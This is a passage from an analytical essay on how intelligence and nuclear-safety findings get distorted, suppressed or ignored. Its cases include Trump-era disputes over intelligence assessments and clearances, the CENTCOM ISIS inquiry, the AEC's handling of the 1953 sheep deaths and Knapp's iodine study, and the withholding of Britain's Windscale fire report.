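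The order of events fits Rovner's oversell model well. The White House ignored the February assessment until Trump had publicly committed himself and a newspaper had exposed the contradiction. Kent asked for the rethink four days later. Rovner focuses mainly on voters, legislators and parties who can defeat a policy, but in this case judges had that power. By May, courts had temporarily blocked further use of the Act.

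### The Iran damage assessment

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report, leaked within days, found that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. Trump rejected the finding and said the program had been "completely and fully obliterated". AP's *Trump's Latest Rejection of Intelligence Assessments Reflects a Long Distrust* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth played the report down as preliminary, and that the White House planned to limit the sharing of classified information because of the leak. In August the administration dismissed the agency's director.

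Curlee writes that it dismissed him for damage assessments that contradicted the president. She may be right, but she cites no order, document or witness to the decision. Anger about the leak, or a quarrel unrelated to Iran, could also have led to the dismissal. A written reason from the time, or testimony from someone who took part, would be much better evidence of motive. Other analysts could easily have reached Curlee's conclusion without such evidence, even if it was wrong, because they knew what the agency had found, how the president had reacted and what had happened to its director.

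The motive is also unclear in the case of the State Department's intelligence bureau. According to Newsmax's *WSJ* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the bureau's analysts judged in 2025 that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had little incentive to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine, while the CIA was more hopeful. The bureau's dissent was not suppressed, since it reached the president's daily brief before Trump met Putin in Alaska that August. The department later dismissed several of the bureau's analysts. It called this a "reorganization", but former officials said it had targeted people who doubted the administration's views. The Alaska meeting produced no progress toward peace, which supports the analysts' judgment but does not show why the department dismissed them.

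### Clearances and the administration's case

Intelligence officers need a security clearance for classified work and for most contractor jobs after they leave government. Revoking a clearance can end a career without a dismissal, and can punish people who have already retired. An officer may appeal to a panel, but the agency head can ignore its advice.

By Curlee's count, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on his first day in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more in August 2025, including that of a leading Russia expert. Before the 2020 election, the 51 had signed a public letter saying that the release of e-mails belonging to Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation. Curlee also cites the CIA's retraction of 19 old reports and the criminal referral of John Brennan, its former director, over the 2016 Russia assessment. She says the administration also fired her from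 the National Security Council staff in 2025 because she is transgender.

The administration says it took these measures in response to earlier politicization. Gabbard accused the 37 of "politicization or weaponization of intelligence", and her office said she was working to end both. This argument has some basis, since Zulauf had reported bias among some China analysts and the CIA's 2025 review had faulted Brennan over the Steele dossier. A president has good reason to remove analysts who withhold intelligence because they dislike what he might do with it.

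That justifies action against particular people for particular conduct. Gabbard's office gave no examples of what Collins had done wrong, and Zulauf's finding about China in 2020 is not evidence about work on a Venezuelan gang in 2025. Revoking dozens of clearances together also makes it hard for anyone still in the agencies to tell which behavior to avoid, so their safest course is to stay away from anything a leader might later call political.

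Gabbard's loyalty did not guarantee her influence. In March 2025 she testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Trump said in June, "I don't care what she said." In March 2026, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, members of Congress asked her whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, and she said that was for the president to determine. She and John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, also refused to say whether they had warned Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route.

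Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, argues in *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering*, published in The Contrarian, that Trump had either ignored a warning or received one with too little emphasis. But intelligence chiefs may also refuse to answer questions about such warnings to keep their advice to a president confidential, so their public silence is weak evidence of what he heard in private. Curlee thinks retaliation helped leave the White House unprepared for the closure, though she allows that the White House may also have shut out or ignored analysis. If it ignored a clear warning, the failure was neglect, and retaliation had not silenced the analysts.

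### Fewer joint assessments

Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Reuters published an account of these changes from eight current and former officials and people briefed on them. In the version published as The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, two former officials and one current official said that some analysts were avoiding assessments that conflicted with the White House's views because they feared retaliation. None of the three gave a name or said which topics the analysts were avoiding. This evidence is thin, but the behavior it describes is what punishment would produce.

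Reuters had better evidence that joint work had broken down. Two officials said the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, though it still shared intelligence and helped with some reports. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for work on Iran and Russia, and had also lost staff. Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's work. An official in the director's office said output was close to "historic trendlines", which could be true even if none of it focused on the war.

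The CIA seems to have withdrawn mainly because of a feud with Gabbard's office. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* reports that the two clashed over a task force Gabbard set up in April 2025. The CIA said the group bypassed the usual rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while Gabbard's officials said the CIA kept blocking the group's access. Reuters later traced the infighting to her office's revocation of clearances. Neither account suggests that the CIA withdrew because someone wanted a different judgment about Iran.

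The withdrawal still makes cherry-picking easier. The Tren de Aragua memo put the FBI's dissent beside the majority's view and explained why they differed. When each agency writes separately, a policymaker can choose to read only the paper that supports the policy. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, said officials "can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

Congress also received less intelligence. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending it intelligence reports after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The office also stopped briefing lawmakers on election threats. A leader who controls which intelligence reaches Congress has less need to change what analysts write. Senator Fulbright could challenge Laird in 1969 partly because Helms had briefed his committee.

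### After Gabbard

Gabbard announced her resignation on 22 May 2026, citing her husband's cancer. An unnamed source told Reuters that the White House had forced her out, but a White House spokesman said she was leaving because of the diagnosis, according to Prothom Alo's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's top US intelligence official*. By then the National Intelligence Council had lost another chair, an ally of Gabbard's, leaving it without a leader for the second time in under a year, according to Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026).

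Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence and told him to shrink the office. *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pulte soon dismissed six of Gabbard's political appointees and sent 45 career officers back to their home agencies. One source told CBS News that these people had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Even the Democrats who warned Pulte against large cuts accepted that there was room for "responsible reductions", and a Republican Senate staffer said Republican senators were impressed with him.

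In early July dozens more officials received termination notices. Anews' *Acting US director of national intelligence began to fire dozens* (2026), summarizing a report by the broadcaster MS NOW, quotes an unnamed intelligence official saying the administration was removing people "who they believe are deep state". Intelligence leaders reportedly claimed that those dismissed had failed to provide complete assessments. Four former senior officials, also unnamed, said they had never known officers to withhold information from senior leaders, and one called the idea "absurd". Zulauf's finding about China analysts shows that the idea is not absurd, but Zulauf did not identify anyone Pulte dismissed. The former officials' stronger argument was that the director's office receives its intelligence from other agencies, so Ratcliffe was more likely than Pulte to know of any withholding.

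On 28 July Pulte announced a fifth round of terminations and a staff reduction of about 30 percent within weeks. Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy (2026), in *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts*, calculated that this could mean more than 300 people. Pulte announced the cuts with an attack on "the bloated and corrupt elite class", so the remaining analysts could reasonably wonder whether their colleagues had been dismissed because they were not needed or because they were under suspicion. The reason matters because analysts could infer little about which conclusions were safe from cuts made only to save money.

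Jay Clayton, previously the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, became director in August. He has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats, and a US official told Reuters that he recognizes the council's value. One intelligence official said the CIA had resumed co-authoring some of the council's assessments in recent months, according to another version of the Reuters story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. These steps may repair relations between the agencies and with Congress, but officials told Reuters that analysts feared retaliation even after Clayton had taken over.

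## How slanted analysis is detected and what protects analysts

Outsiders have trouble confirming that analysts are avoiding unwelcome conclusions out of fear. Investigators can compare drafts, question analysts, survey them, or check their estimates against later events. Between 2015 and 2017, they tried all four methods on the intelligence directorate of US Central Command, the military headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East.

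### The Central Command inquiry

The Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and two months later the United States began bombing the group to help Iraq's army. On 28 May 2015 an analyst at Central Command complained that his leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were performing well and the Islamic State was struggling. A colleague made similar charges, and both accused Major General Steven Grove, the director of intelligence, and his deputy, Gregory Ryckman. Grove and Ryckman denied wrongdoing.

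The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) drew on 120 witnesses, 152 sworn interviews and more than 17 million files. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017), the acting inspector general told Congress that his staff had not substantiated the charge of falsification. Only a few witnesses had called any assessment false, and none had given an example that supported the charge. His staff also found no systematic or intentional distortion, but they found a "troubling and widespread perception" of it. Almost half of the analysts they interviewed at the command's intelligence center who gave an opinion thought the intelligence was being skewed.

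Many of these analysts alleged that editors demanded more proof of bad news than of good, which can slant a paper even if everything in it is true. Investigators found that Grove was cautious and gave great weight to American officers training and advising the Iraqi forces. His directorate sometimes left out intelligence that those officers had not confirmed. Ryckman wrote on one slide that analysts should "NEVER" comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters, and later changed this to "VERY SELDOM". McCone made a similar mistake in 1963, when he had the people running a program correct an estimate of its progress. A confirmation rule can slant an assessment even if everyone applies it in good faith, so these assessments could have been slanted even though no intent was proven.

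### Comparing drafts

The investigators checked for slant by drawing a random sample of 140 intelligence products from 1,301 and finding 3,442 drafts of them. They had both the first and final versions of 137 products. In these, they counted every edit that made the Islamic State or the Iraqi forces look stronger or weaker, and judged whether each document's overall tone had changed.

| What changed | Rosier for the American campaign | Gloomier | Statistically significant at 90 percent? |
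|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits about the Islamic State | 30 | 15 | No |
| Single edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 | No |
| Overall tone on the Islamic State | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Overall tone on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 | No |

The results are mixed. If each edit were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen only about 4 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42 percent of the time. This simple calculation cannot overrule the investigators' test, which accounted for the types of product and the many unchanged ones. It also treats every edit as independent, which several edits to one document hardly are. Still, it suggests that the sample is weak evidence that the editing had no slant.

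Even if edits clearly slanted the analysis in one direction, that would not show why the editors made them. Editors changed "flee" to "leave" in one account of Iraqi troops, and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress" in another. The complainants' supporters thought these edits made failures sound less serious, while other witnesses said the leaders wanted unemotional military terms. Edits changed the tone of 32 products, but investigators could find the reason for a change in only one of them.

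Comparing drafts also misses whatever analysts never wrote. The Department of Defense Inspector General believed that some analysts had begun to "self-censor" and did not submit assessments that conflicted with what they thought their leaders wanted. If every analyst in an office were too frightened to write such assessments, comparing drafts might show no suspicious edits. The Intercept (2024), reporting on a study by the RAND research institute, quotes John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who called this "politicization by omission". He said that during the Obama years analysts left issues out of regular updates because the results might displease superiors.

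### Asking analysts

Interviews can uncover omissions, but analysts have to guess at their leaders' motives. Grove once rebuked a staff officer in front of a large audience over briefing slides, and analysts took this as punishment for making the Islamic State look successful. Investigators found that the slides had gone to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before Grove or his commander, General Lloyd Austin, had heard the briefing, and they considered the criticism legitimate. But Austin had complained to Grove that the slides differed from what Grove had recently told a congressional delegation, and wanting analysis to match what Congress has already heard is close to what the analysts feared.

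The commander of the intelligence center said he had told Grove eight or ten times that analysts believed their leaders were imposing a narrative, but Grove remembered only one such conversation.

The House Joint Task Force (2016), made up of three Republican congressmen, ran a smaller inquiry and interviewed five of the command's analysts. Pentagon officials insisted on attending. Four more analysts declined to take part and gave no reasons, and the congressmen worried that some feared reprisals.

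Anonymous surveys reduce that fear. Every year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks analysts whether anyone has tried to distort or suppress analysis they were working on, despite persuasive evidence. At Central Command, 41 percent of those who answered yes or no in 2015 said yes, compared with 23 percent across the military's combatant commands. Central Command's figure was 16 percent in 2014 and 22 percent in 2016.

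The rise fits the complaints, but only 125 people from the command took part in 2015, about 11 percent of the directorate's staff, and anyone could have answered twice. The 45 who said yes were less than 4 percent of the staff, so the true share could have been anywhere from that figure, if nobody else had seen distortion, to 41 percent or more. The survey was better at showing where analysts thought the problem was. Among those with an opinion, 81 percent rated their immediate supervisor satisfactory at protecting analysis from distortion, but only 38 percent said the same of more senior managers, down from 70 percent a year earlier.

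In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic on a newer survey, which the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity conducts every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes his report that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since President Trump returned to office. Harris relied on people familiar with the results, which the agency has not published. The survey was voluntary, and it is unclear how many of the thousands of employees who help produce analysis responded, so outsiders cannot tell how common the worry is.

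Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of Harris's article, adds that most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers. Many criticized Tulsi Gabbard, who had recently left as director of national intelligence, for dismissing two senior officials over the Tren de Aragua assessment and for revoking clearances. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency was committed to independent analysis.

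CIA analysts, like those at Central Command, seem to trust the managers closest to their work more than the leaders above them. But Gabbard ran a different office, so some respondents may have been reacting to news about her rather than to interference with their own papers. Publishing how many analysts had experienced an attempt to change their work would help separate these two reactions.

### Checking estimates against events

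A run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of slant than a single wrong estimate, because honest analysts are often wrong. The House Joint Task Force compared Central Command's work on four campaigns in Iraq with what happened, and found it "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted". The command's public statements were also too hopeful. In spring 2015 officials announced that the Islamic State was losing ground, and a week after one such statement the group captured the city of Ramadi.

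Four campaigns are a small sample. Analysts who were equally likely to err either way would have a one in sixteen chance of being too optimistic about all four, and errors in a single war are likely to share a cause. One possible cause is that the United States collected less intelligence in Iraq because it had far fewer troops there than before 2011. The congressmen's finding about reports from the field is stronger evidence of slant. Leaders often cited these reports as a reason to change an assessment, but nobody interviewed could recall a case in which the reports had made an assessment more pessimistic.

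Analysts may also disagree about what counts as success. When the complaints became public, Rovner suggested in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that Central Command might reasonably count the campaign a success if it killed many fighters without risking American troops. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency might instead look for recaptured territory and political progress. He thought either side could be slanting its work, and saw no evidence that the White House was involved.

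Investigators can partly allow for such differences by asking other agencies that saw similar intelligence. When the Pentagon's investigators did so, some officials saw little difference between Central Command's assessments and their own, while others found the command's somewhat more optimistic. One official placed the command's assessments "within the range of feasible" but often at the hopeful end. None thought they were unreasonable. Nobody has shown that the command's leaders meant to deceive, but its work probably did lean toward optimism, because they relied on officers with a stake in the Iraqi forces and questioned bad news harder than good news.

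### The safeguards and who controls them

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets common standards for American analysts. These include objectivity, independence from political considerations and timeliness, according to a survey by ODNI. The directive gives analysts a written rule to cite, and both Central Command complainants cited it. But Curlee points out that it binds analysts and not the leaders who bury their work. The director of national intelligence can also rewrite it, and leaders can use the standards against analysts. In February 2026 the CIA cited the standards when it retracted or revised 19 reports.

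The directive also protects recorded dissent, which puts the minority's view in front of the same reader as the majority's. In late 2014 Grove and Ryckman began requiring analysts to consult one of them before giving the command's official view of another agency's paper. According to the House Joint Task Force, leaders also arranged for Grove, as director of intelligence, to be notified when analysts wanted to dissent formally from another agency's analysis. An analyst who disagreed with Grove could therefore expect him to hear of the dissent. The Pentagon's investigators thought it reasonable for leaders to approve official positions, but found that many analysts believed informal discussion with other agencies had been banned.

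An ombudsman gives analysts someone outside their management chain to complain to. But the intelligence agencies' ombudsman works in the director of national intelligence's office and reports up the same chain, which Curlee calls "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". As ombudsman, Barry Zulauf still criticized his own director in the 2020 election inquiry, though he expected he might lose his job for it.

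Inspectors general have more independence and better access to evidence. Central Command's computers automatically kept copies of senior officials' e-mails, so Grove and Ryckman could not have hidden theirs from investigators by deleting them. Inspectors general can also be slow. The Pentagon's report came out twenty months after the first complaint, by which time Austin and Grove had left their posts. The complaint went from the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general to the one for all the intelligence agencies, and then to Congress. At first officials were unsure whether the whistleblower law covered an analyst from that agency who worked at a military command.

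Congress is outside the executive branch but depends on it for documents and witnesses. The Pentagon gave the task force only some of the reports it requested. Leaders and Congress may also fail to act on the information they receive. Intelligence leaders received the survey results in December 2015, but the task force found that they had taken no "demonstrable steps" to improve conditions at the command.

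| Safeguard | Who can weaken or remove it | Does a complaint pass through the person complained of? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | The director of national intelligence | Often, because managers apply it to drafts |
| Recorded dissent | Leaders who control the text or its release | It can, if leaders require notice of dissents |
| The agencies' ombudsman | The director of national intelligence | Yes, if the complaint is about the director |
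| Inspector general | The president | Usually not, unless it concerns the president |
| Congressional committees | An administration that withholds documents or witnesses | No, once the complaint reaches them |

### The 2026 proposals

Curlee wants Congress to write the analytic standards into law so that a director could not change them alone. Any recall or substantive revision of a report would need a written reason, which would go to the intelligence committees along with any dissents. The ombudsman would report directly to those committees and could not be removed without advance written notice. Congress would also receive written notice when a director removed the chair of the National Intelligence Council or one of its senior analysts, and the ombudsman would review the decision.

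One objection is that voters elect a president, and analysts should not be able to block the president's appointees. Most of these proposals would still let a director overrule or remove analysts, but the director would have to explain why. Her proposal on security clearances goes further by making the appeal panel's findings binding on the agency head. That would protect dissenters but take a security decision away from the official who has to answer for a mistake.

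Requiring written reasons is the easiest proposal to defend. It would have made the CIA tell the committees what was wrong with each of the 19 reports. But a vague reason might technically satisfy the law. Just Security reports that after Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, her deputy chief of staff said they had been "politicizing intelligence". A formal notice could repeat that phrase without explaining anything, so the ombudsman's review matters more than the notice. The rule on recalls would also have done little at Central Command, where the disputed edits came before publication. With a log of who changed each draft and why, investigators could have settled the question they were unable to answer for 31 of 32 products.

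Gates's worry that policymakers will not read analysts who keep their distance applies most to the ombudsman. Betts notes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that partisans on both sides claim the agencies are gravely politicized. If complaints go straight to Congress, one party may use them against the president, and policymakers who expect this may stop sharing their thinking with analysts. Rules that made leaders afraid to edit would also do harm. Austin wanted a shorter daily summary, so Grove's directorate cut it from more than ten pages to two or three. Some analysts saw this as a way to control the content, and others saw it as an improvement for a busy commander.

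These drawbacks seem acceptable for a rule that requires reasons and leaves the decision with the director. Curlee doubts that any law could restrain an administration willing to bend it, and claims only that her proposals would add "friction".

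## Radiation and reactor safety staff in secret nuclear programs

The analysts at Central Command could complain to investigators from outside their headquarters, and other agencies had seen much of the same intelligence. Radiation and reactor safety officials in secret nuclear programs had far less outside support. Their employer usually set the schedule for production or testing, so their warnings could delay its main work. It also classified their findings and decided who could read them. Such secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will check a judgment, and advisers stay truthful largely because their judgments are checked.

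A danger in a secret nuclear program can go unaddressed for four reasons. Someone may alter the safety official's finding, withhold it from people who need it, or read it and ignore it. Or nobody may have found the danger yet. Only altering the finding is politicization in the narrow sense, because the other cases don't change what the official wrote. Pillar's wider definition would also cover withholding if leaders used the remaining evidence to mislead.

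### The sheep deaths of 1953

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons, exploded eleven devices in Nevada between 17 March and 4 June 1953. About 11,710 sheep were grazing in areas that received fallout, and 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died that spring and summer. The fullest account is a court opinion by Sherman Christensen, the federal judge who heard the ranchers' lawsuit, *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982).

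Four veterinarians were among the first to investigate. The carcasses were already gone, so they examined surviving sheep. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian at a Navy radiation laboratory, reported in June that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores looked exactly like those on cattle burned by the first atomic test in 1945. Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service described lambs that were about half the normal size, most of them born dead.

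In October Paul Pearson, who directed the AEC's work on biology and medicine, sent Veenstra new dose calculations and asked whether he still held his opinion. Eight days later the investigators met at Los Alamos, where an AEC official named Dunning drafted a short statement that most of the evidence was against fallout as a contributing cause. Those present signed it, according to Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015), but Veenstra, Holmes and Thompsett still disagreed. In January 1954 the AEC announced that radiation had not caused the deaths. Utah's health department reviewed the AEC's report but did not endorse it.

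The AEC relied heavily on its estimate of the dose. Pearson had reported that the sheep could have received no more than 5 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), far too little to harm them. He cited readings of 2 to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep but omitted that they were taken 26 days after the exposure. Fallout loses about nine-tenths of its intensity for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. By that rule, the readings imply a total of roughly 16 to 33 roentgens for a sheep that fallout reached five hours after the blast. This estimate is crude because dust caught in the wool makes the dose to the body look higher than it was, while dust that has fallen off makes it look lower. Christensen thought the true range might be 30 to 100 roentgens or higher. Veenstra, however, considered the external dose negligible and worried about the fallout the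 sheep had swallowed.

AEC staff also disagreed about their fallout maps. One wrote that a spot marked 10 roentgens should be changed to 5 to match a report. He said the readings could support either figure, but he trusted the lower one more. Another thought, partly because of burns on horses in the area, that activity just east of the test site was about five times what the map showed.

The AEC had better evidence than the maps. Scientists at Hanford, its plutonium plant in Washington State, had been feeding radioactive iodine to sheep since 1949. By 1952 Leo Bustad had found that ewes on high daily doses bore lambs much like those Holmes later saw in Utah. Of the nine lambs in one group, four were stillborn, the other five weighed about half as much as normal, and the mothers had too little milk. The AEC released a different paper by Bustad, which concluded that the Utah sheep showed no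 evidence of the damage seen in the experiments. He mentioned his results on newborn lambs only by citing the earlier report in footnotes. Bustad later explained that the AEC had asked him only about premature lambing. But only about 20 of the lost lambs were premature, while more than 2,300 had died after a normal pregnancy.

### How the veterinarians' opinions changed

The ranchers sued in February 1955. The next month Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who was helping the government prepare its defense, wrote to Veenstra that he did not want to go into the case "divided within our own Corps". He then spent three hours with Veenstra in San Francisco. On 7 April Veenstra wrote a letter, marked as unsent, that largely defended his original view. He pointed out that the Hanford sheep had been healthy, while the range sheep were underfed and sick. He also thought the range sheep's thyroids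 might have received several times the dose the AEC had calculated, and that investigators had tested very few bone samples.

But Veenstra ended the letter by deferring to Trum, who had told him about a large experimental program at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratories. Veenstra had not known about the program, but he supposed that its conclusions must be more realistic than his own, and he asked to see its data before making any official statement. The same day he wrote a second letter, by hand, giving up his original opinion. An outside scientist could have asked for the results and waited, but Veenstra was a serving officer facing a colleague with access to evidence he had never seen.

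On 9 May Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing his diagnosis and invited him to change whatever he liked. Three days later Trum assured a government lawyer that Veenstra and Thompsett would "definitely state" that they had no evidence of radiation injury. Thompsett signed the letter, with minor changes, on 23 May. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government answered that it knew of no one who "now disagrees".

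Neither side called Thompsett at the trial in 1956. The ranchers' lawyer told the court he had talked to Thompsett and concluded that Thompsett had changed his mind, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). Veenstra testified that radiation was a cause, but Christensen remembered him as unimpressive. In his first judgment, *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Christensen found that the AEC had not warned the herders or tried to learn where their sheep were. He still ruled for the government, because leading experts had told him the doses were harmless and because two of the three men who first suspected radiation had questioned their own diagnosis.

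### Fraud found and reversed

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed many of these documents, and a House subcommittee concluded the next year that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. In 1982 Christensen ruled that government representatives had committed a "fraud upon the court" in the trial he had presided over, and he ordered a new trial. He found no high-level conspiracy and no motive except to keep nuclear testing free from interference.

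The government appealed and won twice, before three judges in *Bulloch v. United States* (Seth, 1983) and before seven in *Bulloch v. United States* (Seth, 1985). Judge Oliver Seth, who wrote both opinions, held that the ranchers had been free to use all the data and question all the witnesses in 1956. Everyone accused of suppressing evidence had denied it under oath. He also accepted the experts' answer to the comparison with Hanford, that the experimental ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not. Two judges dissented in 1985, arguing that the issue was whether the government had tried to make the lamb results harder to find, not whether diligent ranchers could have found them in a footnote.

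The reversal stands, so the finding of fraud has no legal force. But the appeals court had to decide whether the ranchers had proved, by clear and convincing evidence, a fraud serious enough to undo a 25-year-old judgment. A historian can ask the simpler question of whether someone distorted the veterinarians' findings, and the letters provide much of the evidence needed to answer it. While preparing to defend a lawsuit, Trum wrote the text in which Thompsett changed his mind. Thompsett may have come to believe it, though Christensen saw strong signs that he had not. Seth also wrote that the AEC's revisions of its dose figures "were always upward", which is hard to reconcile with the note about changing 10 roentgens to 5.

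None of this shows that fallout killed the sheep. The University of Utah's medical school examined tissue and found exposure to radiation but no acute effects. Two specialists who recalculated the doses for the 1982 hearing supported the AEC's low figures, while Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, calculated much higher doses and blamed fallout. Even if the AEC was right about the cause of the deaths, it could have distorted the opinions of people who disagreed.

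### Knapp and the iodine in milk

Knapp had studied fallout inside the AEC twenty years earlier. Cows that graze on contaminated pasture pass radioactive iodine-131 into their milk, and the iodine concentrates in the very small thyroids of children who drink the milk. The AEC had not properly recognized this hazard during the tests of the early 1950s, so Knapp had no adequate milk measurements from those years. His March 1963 paper, *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (Knapp, 1963), compared the fallout that Nevada tests had left on the ground with the iodine in local milk. He could then use the ratio between the two to estimate earlier doses from ground readings.

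He estimated that a single explosion on 19 May 1953 had given infants in St. George, Utah, an alarming thyroid dose of 120 to 440 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). That explosion was one of the two that had contributed most of the fallout around the sheep.

Knapp sent an early version to Charles Dunham, the head of his division, in September 1962. An archive's record of the covering note, *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962* (Knapp, 1962), shows that it was marked "Official use only". So was Dunham's reply about children's thyroid doses, *Charles L. Dunham memorandum to Harold A. Knapp, October 24, 1962* (Dunham, 1962). Knapp finished a fuller paper on 1 June 1963. Within two weeks, Dunning (1963), of the AEC's Division of Operational Safety, objected to it in a memorandum to the division's director, Nathan Woodruff. Woodruff first passed on only the technical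 comments, so Dunning's objections apparently went beyond technical points. Three days later, in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (Woodruff, 1963), he forwarded the complete memorandum and endorsed all of it.

The critics had reasonable grounds to object, since Knapp was applying a ratio from some tests to another for which nobody had measured the milk. But Gordon Dunning was not a disinterested reviewer. He was deputy director of the division responsible for safety at the tests, and he had apparently drafted the 1953 statement on the sheep. In 1955 Veenstra's colleague Charles Sondhaus had complained that the AEC relied too much on Dunning's own estimates of thyroid dose. Having worked on the original figures, Dunning would have known the data well, but he would also have had his own reputation to defend.

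On 27 June, Knapp answered the comments in a letter to Dunham (Knapp 1963), copied to several senior AEC managers. His colleagues' objections did not keep the finding from the public. The government released his June paper through the Commerce Department that year, and a congressional committee printed his report with its August 1963 hearings.

By then, outside researchers had reached the same general conclusion without knowing about Knapp's work. A citizens' group in St. Louis put the dose to St. George's infants at 100 to 700 rads, and a scientist using a method he considered less reliable put it at 68. These estimates differ by up to a factor of ten, but all of them implied significant exposure. They also left the AEC with less to gain by suppressing Knapp's figures. By 1966 doctors had found no thyroid cancers among the town's exposed children, although one to four cases would have been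 expected by then under a pessimistic assumption about the effects of radiation. This result suggests that the assumption was too pessimistic, but it is weak evidence about the size of the dose.

### Windscale and the Penney report

Windscale, in northwest England, had two air-cooled graphite reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. They were designed to produce a combined 100 kilograms a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By 1957 they were also making tritium for a hydrogen bomb, which the government was hurrying to develop before an international ban on testing. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the piles, had to meet these military demands and also employed the people who judged whether the piles were safe.

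The physicist John Cockcroft gave an early warning that burning uranium could send radioactive material up the chimneys at Windscale, and he recommended filters. The builders disregarded him until late in construction. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) reports that engineers mocked the filters they eventually fitted as "Cockcroft's follies", and it credits the filters with preventing a radiological disaster.

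In October 1957 operators at Windscale heated Pile No. 1 to release energy that radiation had stored in the graphite, a routine procedure called a Wigner release. The core caught fire and burned for 16 hours. The UK Atomic Energy Authority asked William Penney, who led the British bomb project, to chair an inquiry. His committee finished its work on 26 October, but the government did not make the committee's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* public until January 1988.

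Congress had cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. When the report reached Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, President Eisenhower had just agreed, in talks that ended on 25 October, to ask Congress to restore it. In his diary Macmillan praised the report's honesty but feared that publishing it might lose Britain the votes in Congress. He told his Cabinet that publication would not be in the public interest and ordered a rewritten version, and officials recalled the circulating copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*.

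On 8 November the government published a White Paper containing what Macmillan called a "less technical version" by Penney's own committee. Macmillan told the Commons that there was no evidence of "any significant harm to any person, animal or property" (Hansard, 1957). The authorities were then destroying milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Macmillan did promise that the Authority would pay compensation, and he mentioned deficiencies in its organization that needed correcting.

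The substitution lasted for decades. In 1986 a member of Parliament asked when the government had published the "full official report" on the fire. The minister named the White Paper and a later committee's report (Hansard, 1986), although Penney's original was still secret.

When the papers came out in 1988, the Authority's secretary said the main concern had been how full disclosure would look to the Americans. The broadcast record *Windscale accident papers released* (Taylor, 1988) mentions warnings about public confidence in the nuclear industry instead. Both reasons probably played a part, but Macmillan's diary suggests the first mattered more. The British did give a visiting American atomic team information from the inquiry, but a private briefing for specialists would not have helped opponents in Congress.

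An energy minister maintained that the newly opened papers contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public, according to Hansard (1988). If he was right, withholding the report mainly protected the reputations of the Authority and the government. Hansard's *Windscale Fire* records that the government was still withholding a limited number of papers, so outsiders could not fully test his claim. Nobody has shown that Macmillan changed what Penney's committee believed, and the committee's original text survived unaltered, but the White Paper gave its readers only a selective account of the committee's candid finding.

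### The RBMK reactor

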